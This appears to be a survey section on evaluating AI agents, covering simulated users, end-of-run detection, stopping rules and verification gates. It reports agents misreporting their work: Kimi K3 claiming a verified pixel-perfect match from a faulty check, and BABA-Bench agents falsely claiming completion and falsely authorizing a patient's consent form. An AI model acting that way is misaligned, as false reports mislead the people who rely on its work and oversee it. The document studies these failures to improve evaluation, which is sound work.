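Training a model to play users has had mixed results. When Naous and colleagues replaced a GPT-4o user with UserLM-8b on math and coding tasks, the score of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the drop to more realistic conversations. However, UserLM-8b added demands that were not in the original task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often than the GPT-4o user did (43.8% against 1.1%). Some of the drop may therefore reflect harder tasks.

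In customer service, UserLM-8b did worse than ordinary assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100, on which people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Better prompting does not easily solve the problem. A persona prompt based on the study's findings lowered another simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

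Flaws in simulated users are also hard to detect. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of flaw in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or favoring one agent, and tested whether existing measures would detect them. No existing set of measures detected more than six. The measures from Lu, Shea and colleagues detected five, and they almost always scored a group of users told to approve broken work above a sound group. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also introduced a new set of measures that detected all ten, though the same team designed both the flaws and the measures.

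The team then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one that scored best overall, built on Claude Sonnet 5, imitated real users more closely than a simulator from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena. But the SimulatorArena simulator was better at ranking nine agents in the order that real users' reactions implied, with an agreement of 0.67 against 0.44 for the Sonnet 5 simulator (1 means an identical order). A simulator that imitates people well is therefore not necessarily the best for comparing agents.

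### Hints, answers and a second source of error

Simulated users regularly leak hints suited to the agent's situation, which a fixed prompt cannot do because its author wrote it before the agent got stuck. In one test by Naous and colleagues, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

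In software work, a simulated user's hints can do part of the agent's job. In one session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed, the real user complained that the colors in a gaming overlay weren't updating properly, while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix and in which file. Across the replays, this simulator included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. Such help probably benefits a struggling agent more than one that doesn't need it, so it could narrow the measured gap between them.

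A simulated user can also hide an agent's fault by offering information the agent did not ask for. Lu, Shea and colleagues describe a shopping agent that asked a customer for an order number. One simulated customer gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order could not be found. Another also volunteered account details, and the return went through.

Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. In another replay, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered two image files, while a second delivered only instructions for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If its approval ends the conversation, the simulated user, rather than the agent, causes the second run to stop too early.

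A fixed prompt avoids all of these errors, but it would have failed at the first question in the shopping example. The agent needed an order number that only the customer had, and an instruction to proceed would not have supplied it. The agent could only have guessed or given up, and neither would have been much evidence of how well it handles returns.

The choice between a fixed prompt, a script and a simulated user depends mainly on where the necessary information is. If the task description and the agent's tools provide everything, as in most software repairs, a simulated user adds errors and hints but little that the agent needs. If the user has one or two predictable facts, a script can give them to every agent in the same words, provided the harness sends them at the right moment. A simulated user makes most sense when the agent has to find out what the user wants, because no one can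 write those answers in advance.

Evaluators who use a simulated user can limit its effect on the results by specifying exactly what information it has and checking its messages for hints. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend reporting results with several user models. This would show whether a score depends on one particular simulator, but it would not reveal a fault that all of them share, such as being more helpful than a real customer.

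## How the harness detects that a run is over

A harness that sends a fixed prompt needs a rule for when to stop. It relies on an end signal, which is something in the agent's output or the record of the run that tends to appear when the work is over. Each of the common signals can cause the harness to stop too early or too late.

| Signal | The run ends when | Stops too early if | Misses the end if |
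|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or step label | The reply contains set words such as "final step" | The agent uses the words in a plan | The agent finishes in other words |
| Completion token | The reply is an agreed string such as DONE | The agent sends the string with work left to do | The agent adds a sentence to the string |
| Submit tool | The agent calls a tool reserved for handing in work | The agent hands in unfinished work | The agent reports its result in prose |
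| No tool call | The reply contains only text | The agent asks a question or announces a plan | The agent goes on calling tools after finishing |
| Judge model | A second model finds the request fully answered | The judge accepts a partial answer | The judge wants detail that nobody requested |
| Repetition detector | The same action or error keeps recurring | The agent is checking on a slow job | The agent goes in circles with small variations |
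| Hard limit | Turns, tokens or time run out | The agent is still making progress | The agent finished long before |

Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, used a judge model to study attacks that make chat models ask one clarifying question after another. After each turn, a Qwen model read the conversation and decided whether the assistant had completely answered the user's original query, correctly or not. If the answer was incomplete, the same model wrote the user's next message, up to a maximum number of turns. Ignoring correctness makes sense here, because a judge that rejected wrong answers would give the assistant extra attempts. But it also means that a confident wrong answer ends the conversation.

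The simplest repetition detectors look for identical actions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop more broadly, as two consecutive groups of steps where the second repeats the meaning of the first with no observable progress. Its diagnostic tool, AgentScope, uses a language model to make this comparison, so it can catch an agent that rewords the same failed search. However, the loop check took about 85 seconds per run in a sample of 20, longer than any of the tool's other checks.

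A hard limit ends a run without detecting whether the task is complete, and sometimes it fails to end the run. Inspect can be set to shorten a conversation by roughly 30% when it outgrows the model's context window. UK AISI warns that a limit on the number of messages may then not take effect, because the deleted messages no longer count toward it, and suggests considering a time or token limit too.

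### Matching a phrase in the text

Suppose a coding agent must write FINAL STEP when it has repaired a parser and all the tests pass. Under a loose rule, the harness ends the run if the phrase appears anywhere in a reply, regardless of case. Under a strict rule, it ends the run only if the last line of the reply is exactly FINAL STEP.

| The agent writes | Finished? | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
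| "I'll fix the parser first. The final step is to run the tests." | No | Stops too early | Continues |
| "As instructed, I'll write FINAL STEP once the tests pass." | No | Stops too early | Continues |
| "Step 7 of 7: all tests pass." | Yes | Misses the end | Misses the end |
| "The parser works and all tests pass." | Yes | Misses the end | Misses the end |
| "Final step: all tests pass." | Yes | Stops | Misses the end |

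The strict rule avoids both premature stops but misses all three endings, so the harness would send a continuation prompt to an agent that had finished. The rule could still stop other runs too early, because an agent might end its plan by copying the marker onto a line of its own.

Searching for a step number instead is unreliable. If the harness waits for "step 5 of 5", it never detects the end of a run when the agent divides the work into seven steps, and it stops much too soon when the agent divides only the first part of the work into five.

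Even a low error rate becomes serious because the harness applies the rule on every turn. Suppose each unfinished turn has a 2% chance of a false match, and turns are independent. The chance of at least one spurious stop within 40 turns is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^40 = 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55.

If a detector mistakes 2% of unfinished turns for the end of a run, and its errors are independent, it would cut short more than half of 40-turn runs. The chance of stopping a run early is about 18% over 10 turns and about 98% over 200. This penalizes long tasks and models that work in many small steps. To keep the chance below 5% over 40 turns, the error rate per turn would have to be below about 0.13%.

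Turns are probably not independent, since an agent that quotes its instructions once is likely to do so again. Suppose one run in ten has a false match on 20% of its turns and the other runs have none. The average is still 2% per turn, but only about 10% of 40-turn runs end prematurely. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many runs contain a false match as well as the average rate per turn.

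### The submit tool

A submit tool avoids most of these problems because only a call to the tool counts as submitting, so the agent can write about submitting without ending the run.

UK AISI gives two reasons for using a submit tool in Inspect. First, models sometimes stop calling tools by accident. If agents must call submit to finish, the harness can treat a turn without a tool call as a mistake and prompt the agent to continue. Second, a submit tool allows several attempts. When the agent submits, Inspect can run the task's scorer and let the agent try again if the answer is wrong. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but UK AISI argues that several can better model some work, such as an engineer fixing a bug with tests that show whether each fix has succeeded.

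If an agent has several attempts, it can submit an answer to check whether it is right, and a rejected agent learns of a mistake it might not have found by itself. Three attempts with a verdict after each are therefore a different test from one attempt, even if the total budget is the same.

UK AISI notes that a submit tool may not suit every kind of task. But if an evaluator disables it and leaves the other settings unchanged, an agent that pauses by accident loses the rest of its budget. A custom continuation function can prevent this, but it needs another way to detect that the agent has finished.

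A submission also shows only that the agent has chosen to hand in its work, not whether the agent's own review of that work can be trusted.

### Terminal reasons in AGIBenchmark

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as booking a train journey or matching invoices, under several conditions, for 1,080 runs. The only user message told the agent to end by calling a submit tool named finish. If the agent replied with text alone, the harness ended the run at once and marked it incomplete, without sending a reminder.

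A fixed rule gave every run exactly one terminal reason, which is the recorded cause of its end.

| Terminal reason | Runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called finish | 823 | Scored |
| Text reply without a tool call | 165 | Scored as incomplete |
| Repeated identical actions or errors | 35 | Scored |
| Total output limit of 98,304 tokens | 23 | Scored |
| Reply cut off before any action | 12 | Scored |
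| Limit of 48 model requests | 11 | Scored |
| Server could not parse a tool call | 11 | Scored |
| Limit of 64 tool calls, or a time limit | 0 | Scored |
| Server or framework failure, or unknown cause | 0 | Rerun once |

The agents reached the goal in 307 of the 1,080 runs, so at least 516 of the 823 submissions, or 63%, failed the check. Some runs tested how agents handle an unclear reply. For example, a booking system would reply that a request was "submitted" but not yet confirmed, and in half of these runs the booking had not gone through. In 116 runs where an action had silently failed in this way, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor repeated the action, and none of these runs reached the goal. Most of the agents that skipped these steps still called finish.

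The text replies are harder to interpret. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, ended 64 of its 72 runs with a text reply, and all 64 replies were attempted tool calls. Sixty were in an XML-like format that the model server didn't recognize, and the other four were bare lists of arguments. The model had made 202 tool calls that the server parsed correctly, so it usually got the format right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that its score of zero mostly reflects how well its output format suited the server. A reminder might have rescued some of these runs, but nobody tested this, and a model this small might have failed the tasks anyway.

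Similar parsing failures could be recorded under different terminal reasons. The server reported an error for 11 tool calls it couldn't parse, but it passed the 64 from Nemotron 3 Nano through as ordinary text. An evaluator who counted only the reported errors would have missed most of the failures.

Cohere's North Mini Code ended 53 runs with text replies, none of which were failed tool calls. Such replies include final summaries. If an agent books the right train and hotel, sends the itinerary and then writes a closing summary instead of calling `finish`, the run counts as a failure, even though the traveler has everything she needs.

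Zhu and colleagues fixed the no-reminder rule in advance so that they could not adjust it to the results. That is a good reason to fix a rule in advance, but they could have done the same with a rule that allowed one reminder. Their rule measures both whether a model can do the task and whether it follows the finishing instruction on the first try.

Terminal reasons can also reveal faults in the tools. In a pilot, a model outside the main test repeated the same malformed call several times because two error messages lacked instructions for correcting it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the messages before the main runs. A repetition detector would have recorded these loops as failures by the agent.

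### Runs left out of the score

If unfinished runs are mostly failures, scoring only the runs that ended properly raises a model's score. The increase is largest for models that often fail to finish.

Counting only the runs in which a model called finish can make a model look better because it called finish less often. In AGIBenchmark, Gemma 4 E4B and the larger of two LFM2.5 models each reached the goal in 5 of 72 runs (6.9%), but Gemma called finish in 69 runs and LFM2.5 in 55. If every successful run ended with a call to finish, as the rules imply, counting only runs that ended this way would give success rates of 7.2% (5 of 69) for Gemma and 9.1% (5 of 55) for LFM2.5.

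Coalson and colleagues report a more extreme case. They calculate accuracy only over conversations that the judge considered complete. On a set of school math problems, Mistral-22B normally scored 92.4% and averaged one turn. With a system message meant to prolong conversations, the average rose to 9.6 turns and accuracy to 100%. This is probably because few conversations reached a complete answer and those few happened to be correct, rather than because the message made the model better at math. The accuracy column is still useful for checking the answers users get, but it doesn't measure how many users get one.

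Zhu and colleagues avoid this bias by keeping every assigned run in the denominator. They count an agent that exhausts its budget as a failure, because the budget is part of the test. They repeat a run only if the infrastructure failed, using the same random seed, and keep both records. If a run still can't be scored, they calculate the result twice, counting the run once as a failure and once as a success. For example, if 40 of 100 runs succeeded and 10 couldn't be scored, they would report a range of 40% to 50%. Dropping the 10 runs would give 44.4%, which looks more precise than the evidence allows.

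In one evaluation, eleven runs were accidentally repeated when work moved between rented machines. The three pairs that ran on the same machine both times were identical. The eight pairs that ran under two different graphics-driver versions all diverged despite having the same seed, and in three of them the two runs ended for different reasons. A rerun on another machine is therefore closer to a fresh attempt than to a repeat of the original, so an evaluator shouldn't grant one just because the first result looks odd.

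### Defining a premature end

A terminal reason shows what ended the run but not whether it ended at the right time. Bi and colleagues offer formal definitions of both errors. Let H be the history of the run, endReq(H) the conditions for finishing that it contains, and output_last the agent's last output. Premature termination occurs when

not goalMet(output_last, endReq(H)).

Here goalMet is a judgment, usually by a language model, of whether the output satisfies the conditions. For the opposite error, which Bi and colleagues call a termination miss, let n_f be a step in which the agent gives a final output, and N_post the set of the agent's later steps. A termination miss occurs when there is an n_f for which

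|N_post| > 0 and continued(n_f, N_post).

In words, the agent gave its final answer and then went on reasoning or calling tools.

The definition of premature termination doesn't mention the budget, so besides runs that the agent ends early, it covers runs that hit their limit halfway through, which a continuation prompt could not have helped. It is also based on the agent's output rather than the state of the files or database, so a run in which the agent falsely reports a successful booking in the required format might pass as complete.

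The definition of a termination miss requires the agent to have given a final answer, but not to have completed the task. An agent that notices a mistake in its answer and corrects it would count as a miss. So would an agent that finished correctly but then received a prompt to continue, though there the harness caused the error. To separate these cases, an evaluator has to check the state of the work when the agent answered and whether the harness sent a message afterwards.

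Other researchers use simpler definitions based on turn counts. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to build 104 Python libraries from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. The agents had no turn limit and received no messages after the initial instruction. The paper counted a run as an early termination if the agent called finish in fewer than 100 turns, and as a non-finish if it never called finish.

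| Model | Finished in under 100 turns | Never called finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 | 37.0% |

The differences are large, and the models that stopped sooner did worse. But the early-termination rate doesn't measure whether the work was complete. An agent that builds a small library correctly in 80 turns counts as terminating early, while one that abandons a large library after 150 turns doesn't. Ding and colleagues attribute early termination to overconfidence, and suggest that Qwen3-Thinking's reasoning leads it to conclude that its code works. This is possible, but the number of turns doesn't show why an agent stopped.

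The non-finish category combines agents that stop to wait for a user with agents that run until the system times out. A continuation prompt might help the first group but not the second. Ding and colleagues say that GPT-5 tends to stop and ask whether it should proceed, so many of its runs probably belong to the first group. In one passage, they cite the 13.4% early-termination figure as evidence of this waiting, although their definition puts agents that wait for a user in the non-finish category.

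GPT-5's percentages also seem to be based on fewer tasks than the other models'. Ding and colleagues say that the non-finish rate is a share of all 104 tasks, and the other two models' figures fit this. GPT-5's don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 104, but they match 13 and 82 out of 97 exactly. This suggests that seven runs are missing. If so, GPT-5's non-finish rate over all 104 tasks is between 79% and 86%, so the broad conclusion would still hold.

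### Checking a detector against hand-labeled transcripts

Before relying on a detector, an evaluator can test it on transcripts where people have marked when the work was complete. The transcripts have to come from runs that the detector did not control, because a run it stopped would not show whether the agent would have done more.

The labelers need a written definition of completion and should check the state of the work, or they may be misled by the same confident wording as the detector. It helps if two people label each transcript without seeing the detector's output. They can settle disagreements by going back to the definition. Zhu and colleagues checked their scoring programs in a similar way. They had a second scorer written from the task descriptions and compared it with the original on all 1,080 runs. The two agreed on every goal outcome but disagreed 12 times on secondary criteria.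 The second scorer had misread the description in nine of these cases, and the original had been too lenient in three. Reference labels can also be wrong, so a disagreement is not always the detector's error.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure because most turns are not endings. In a 40-turn run with one ending, a detector that never stops anything is right 97.5% of the time. It is more informative to report three figures:

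- the share of runs that the detector stops before the work is complete
- the share of completed runs that it fails to stop
- the number of extra turns before it stops the rest

These figures should be reported separately for each model. A detector that works well on 14 models could still fail on one that writes its tool calls in an unusual format, as Nemotron 3 Nano did, and an average would hide this.

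The sample also has to be fairly large. If a detector makes no false matches in n independent unfinished turns, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its false-match rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 0.13% needed for 40-turn runs would therefore take about 2,300 unfinished turns without a false match, or around 60 such runs. The number needed is probably higher, because false matches tend to cluster within runs.

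A random sample of transcripts may contain few difficult cases, such as plans that mention the final step or summaries that omit the expected word, so an evaluator should add some deliberately. Zhu and colleagues tested their scorers with 147 scripted wrong solutions, each of which had to fail for a particular reason. Scripted cases show which errors a detector can make, but the evaluator should exclude them from error rate estimates because their frequency is artificial. An evaluator who changes the rule after seeing its mistakes needs new transcripts for the final test.

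Using a language model to label the transcripts would save time, but the evidence that it would label them accurately is weak. Bi and colleagues tested automated diagnosis on 303 runs into which they had inserted known failures. A plain language-model judge identified the right type of failure, out of ten, in about 18% to 21% of runs. AgentScope did so in 42% to 46%, even though it got credit if any of the types it suggested was correct. Deciding whether a run is over should be easier than choosing among ten types of failure. But every run in this test contained a failure, so the results don't measure how often either method would report a failure in a run that had ended properly.

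## When a completed self-check ends the run

Some harnesses end a run when the agent reports that it has reviewed its own work. An evaluator who later finds "self-check completed" in the log could interpret it in four ways.

| Possible meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The agent says it checked | The agent's message |
| The agent ran a check | A matching tool call in the transcript |
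| The check passed | The output of that tool call |
| The work is correct | A verifier that tests what the task requires |

A harness that searches the agent's message for such a report establishes only that the agent says it checked. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the check itself was faulty. Kimi K3 had to design a game-console chip whose simulated video output matched a reference picture pixel by pixel. It could not see the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared that model's output with the chip's. It fixed most of the mismatch. Then, instead of fixing the rest, it compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, found no difference and took this as proof that the outputs matched. When the harness, openJiuwen, prompted it to re-check every requirement, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison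 and again reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

The agent ran a check, and it passed. If the harness had recorded "self-check completed", a reader would probably have assumed the picture was right, but the record would show only that the agent had written a sentence about it.

This run was fairly typical. In the same harness, Kimi K3 failed 45 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same statement, the work would have been correct in only 18 of the 53 runs that included it, or 34%. In three of the failed runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test, and its work failed the grader's tests on those same points.

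Li and colleagues attribute the error to the missing acceptance criterion. No harness in their study gave the agent the grader's criteria, so the agent had to write its own test, which could contain the same misunderstanding as its work. This did not make the error inevitable. In another harness, the same model also had to write its own test for the console task, but it fixed the remaining defect and passed.

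### What different stopping rules accept

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, compared stopping rules on small synthetic data tasks, such as looking up a value, adding figures or ranking items. The main test used 36 tasks that Liu had held back during development. Each task appeared once in a sound state, where the agent had evidence for everything it reported, and eight times with a planted fault. The fault was either a missing or altered answer, or evidence that did not exist, came from a failed tool call, or concerned the wrong entity or date.

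| Stopping rule | Faulty states accepted (of 288) | Sound states refused (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion token | 252 | 0 |
| Self-check | 252 | 0 |
| Simple heuristic | 252 | 0 |
| Critic from an existing code base | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the whole trace | 56 | 18 |
| Reference rule that knows the right answers | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence certificate | 0 | 0 |

The self-check did no better than a bare completion token. But the figure of 252 is exactly seven faults in each of 36 tasks, and the eighth is probably the one where the agent keeps repeating a tool call without declaring that it is done. The two rules therefore seem to have accepted every state in which the agent declared completion. If so, the figure depends on which faults Liu planted and does not show how often agents stop wrongly in practice.

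Some faulty states contained the right answer. The rule that had access to the right answers accepted 144 faulty states, apparently because half of the faults corrupt the evidence without changing the answer. Liu counts these as unsafe completions, which makes sense for someone who has to rely on the agent's work, but a benchmark that grades only the final answer would count them as successes.

The judge that read the whole trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught most of the faults but rejected half of the sound states. A newer model might do better. Some designers, however, want a strict judge. *CANDID* (2026) describes a gate for desktop computer agents whose judge is instructed to "Prefer false negatives over false positives." The judge must see evidence that the agent saved a file or sent a message. If the judge accepts the work but mentions any doubt, the harness still does not let the run end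 and returns feedback. This should reduce premature stops, but an agent that has done the work without leaving visible evidence may have to continue unnecessarily.

### How the evidence certificate works

Liu's certificate replaces the agent's general assurance with a specific claim that a program can recalculate. Suppose an agent must report a shop's total sales for March. Liu's method would use three records:

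- The contract lists the answers that the task requires, the calculations allowed and the entities and dates that the evidence must cover. The agent does not write it.
- The ledger records each tool call, including what it returned, whether it succeeded and what it covered.
- The certificate is the agent's proposal. For each answer, it gives a value, the ledger entries that support it and the calculation that connects them.

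The agent might report sales of $12,400, cite four weekly figures and name addition as the calculation. A deterministic program then checks the certificate in this order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It contains every required answer and no forbidden extras.
3. The cited entries exist, and the tool calls behind them succeeded.
4. There are the right number of entries, and they cover the right shop and dates.
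5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation gives the reported value, within a set tolerance.

If R is the contract, E the ledger and C the certificate, the rule is

V(C, E, R) = complete if every claim that R requires passes every check against E, and continue otherwise.

An agent that cites February's figures fails the fourth check, and one that adds the right figures incorrectly fails the sixth. But the certificate can pass with a wrong total if the shop's database contains a wrong figure. It can also pass if the contract omits a necessary requirement. The certificate shows that the recorded evidence supports the answer under the contract, which is considerably more than a self-check shows, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

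Liu planted faults to match the checks and acknowledges that this favored the certificate, which makes the perfect score in the main test less impressive. Removing individual checks shows how close the match was. Without the check for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 states with missing answers. Removing the recalculation had the same effect for altered values. Removing the check for failed tool calls made no difference, because other checks caught the same states.

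The method also needs tasks whose answers someone can list in advance and recalculate with a fixed set of operations. A sales total meets this requirement, but it would be much harder to write a contract for a research report or a large program.

### What happens after the gate refuses

Liu's second study let the agents continue after a refusal, so it shows whether they could use the extra turns. It used 24 new tasks, each with two starting states, one sound and one incomplete but still repairable by the agent. With four stopping rules and three runs of each combination, this gave 576 runs. An agent had at most four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis left out two tasks that tested faults outside the certificate's assumptions.

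| Stopping rule | Premature stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Supported completions (of 132 starts) | Sound starts wrongly continued (of 66) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic within its full controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model that reads the whole trace | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence certificate | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The certificate reduced premature stops from 40 under the full controller to zero, but produced only five more supported completions. The absence of wrong continuations implies that all 66 sound starts ended in a supported completion. If so, the controller completed 26 of the 66 incomplete starts and stopped prematurely on the other 40, while the certificate completed 31 and left 35 unfinished. Most of the premature stops would then have become runs that used up a very short budget without succeeding.

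The difference of five could also be due to chance, since Liu's 95% interval for it runs from 0 to 9 percentage points. Liu had set out only to show that the certificate did not reduce completions by more than ten points, and the result met that standard. The certificate added about 0.9 turns and 4,650 tokens per run.

The second study also tested three new kinds of fault. The certificate again had no premature stops in 18 runs, while the controller had 6. Supported completions were almost equal, at 31 out of 36 for the certificate and 30 for the controller. This is a fairer test than the original eight faults, but it is small, and the new faults were still breaches of a contract that the program could check.

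### What agents claim when they finish

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) recorded how agents finish their work without artificial faults like Liu's. Its 47 simulated cases were built from the records of patient advocates, who help people obtain care. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and arrange delivery. Each of 14 models attempted every case three times, with a limit of 150 actions, for 1,974 runs in all.

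Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 runs. In 744 of these (71%), the agent ended the run early by calling a tool named finish. Only 219 reached the action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had performed any operation in the simulated world.

An agent can call finish without claiming success, because the tool also asks for a closing summary, where the agent can list what remains. Two reviewers who didn't know the model or the result labeled each summary, and others settled their disagreements. The reviewers found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were false. So at least two-thirds of the 744 early finishes came without a clear claim of completion, and a harness that treats every call to finish as a claim of success would misclassify most of them. The labels are somewhat uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately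 (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Precision is the share of completion claims that were true. It was 68% across all models, with Claude Opus 5 highest at 88% and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest at 30%.

These figures partly reflect how often each model succeeds. Opus 5 reached all required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, so its claims would have been true about that often even if it had made them at random. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 13.5%. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

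odds of success given a claim = odds of success × [P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)].

For Opus 5, the odds of success rose from 0.816/0.184 ≈ 4.4 to 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 given a completion claim, a factor of about 1.7. For Haiku 4.5, they rose from 0.156 to 0.43, a factor of about 2.7. An evaluator therefore learned more from a completion claim in a Haiku run than in an Opus run, even though Haiku's claims were usually false. To judge whether a model's claims work as a stopping signal, an evaluator needs both the precision of the claims and the model's success rate.

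The frequency of false success claims also varies widely between tasks. Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier research in which false success made up 45–48% of failures in one part of a customer-service benchmark and 3% in another. Precision measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of precision on another.

Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule. In one case, the agent filled in a consent form and ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him about either. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case contained a false authorization on that form.

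The agents that finished early could carry out the work but often failed to discover what needed to be done. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Refusing to let the agents finish would have given them more turns, but not the information about whom to call next.

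### Refusing the finish and tracking the work

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested the effect of refusing a finish directly. Their benchmark, PushBench, asks for a definite number of items, so a verifier can tell at any time how much work is left. If V(x) is 1 for a valid item x and 0 otherwise, and D is the set of distinct items submitted so far, a run is complete when

|{x in D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N.

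In one group of tasks, the agent had to find between 10 and 100 matching files or other items in software projects, and in the other, complete between 3 and 20 small jobs, such as checking a data table or correcting a file's metadata. The researchers ran the same tasks with three controllers. The standard controller carried out the agent's actions. The verifier-gated controller also blocked the agent from finishing or turning to the user until the count reached N. The third kept a record of verified progress and used it to steer the agent. The totals below combine three models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, each in two agent programs.

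| Controller | Search tasks completed (of 216 runs) | Sets of small jobs completed (of 144 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43 (20%) | 0 |
| Refuses unsupported finishes | 55 (25%) | 0 |
| Tracks verified progress | 157 (73%) | 50 (35%) |

Refusing unsupported finishes helped a little in the search tasks and not at all in the small jobs. In the search tasks, GPT-5.4 improved from 11 to 17 successes out of 36 in one agent program, but GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3 to 1 in the other.

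The small jobs show why the gate alone achieved so little. Under the standard controller, 27 of the 144 runs stopped prematurely and the other 117 exhausted their budget. With the gate, all 144 exhausted their budget. As in Liu's second study, the gate mostly changed how the runs failed. The agents kept inspecting the same items or never submitted their work, and forbidding them to stop did not fix either problem.

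Besides keeping a list, the controller that tracked progress in the search tasks removed duplicate submissions, moved repeated searches on to the next page and kept a buffer of items the agent had seen but not yet submitted. Cai and colleagues tested these parts separately with GPT-4.1. Removing duplicates did not improve success beyond the gate's 39%. Remembering search pages raised it to 44%, and only the full controller reached 72%. Some of the improvement came from work the harness did for the agent, so an evaluator should not credit all of it to the model.

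A stronger model could do much of this with an ordinary memory system. GPT-5.4 completed 72% of the search tasks with either of two such systems and no gate, about as many as it did with the progress tracker. The same systems barely helped GPT-4.1 mini.

The researchers gave Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, a tool that reported how many of their items had been verified. Both agents completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items and three of nine with 100. Adding instructions to track accepted items, past searches and the number remaining did not change how many tasks either agent completed. The models tested are no longer current, so today's agents would probably complete more tasks.

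### Asking the agent to confirm

A harness without a verifier can still prompt the agent to confirm that the task is complete. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Terminus-2, the reference agent for Terminal-Bench, must mark the task as complete in two consecutive turns before the run ends. Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the official documentation, describes the agent as fully autonomous but omits this step, so its readers would not know that every agent gets a chance to reconsider before grading.

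A confirmation should catch slips, such as an agent setting the completion flag while a command is still running, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken belief. Suppose an agent wrongly declares completion in 40% of its runs. If its second answer were independent of its first, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs would end wrongly. If it repeated 95% of its wrong declarations, the figure would be 38%. In the console-chip run, the second review used the same test as the first, which suggests that repetition can be a serious problem. Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen's request to re-check appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench runs, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs they examined. They read only a small number of pairs, so they may have missed rarer benefits.

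Comparing scores from different harnesses can't establish the effect of asking an agent to confirm that it has finished. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* runs an earlier version of the benchmark with Inspect's standard agent, which normally ends at its first submission. GPT-5 nano scored 12.4% in this setup, compared with 7.9% on the official leaderboard, which used Terminus-2. But another run with Terminus-2, two months after the leaderboard result, scored 13.5%, so the difference probably had more to do with changes to the model or ordinary variation than with confirmation.

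Research on self-correction gives a better idea of when a second look helps. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, given as percentages of the whole question set, show the range of outcomes.

| Questions | Correct at first | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after revision |
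|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

In the logic problems, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check, and all five models improved. On the reasoning questions, Haiku changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. It also lost 8.5 of its 11 points on the expert questions before gaining 11 elsewhere, which looks more like guessing again than finding errors.

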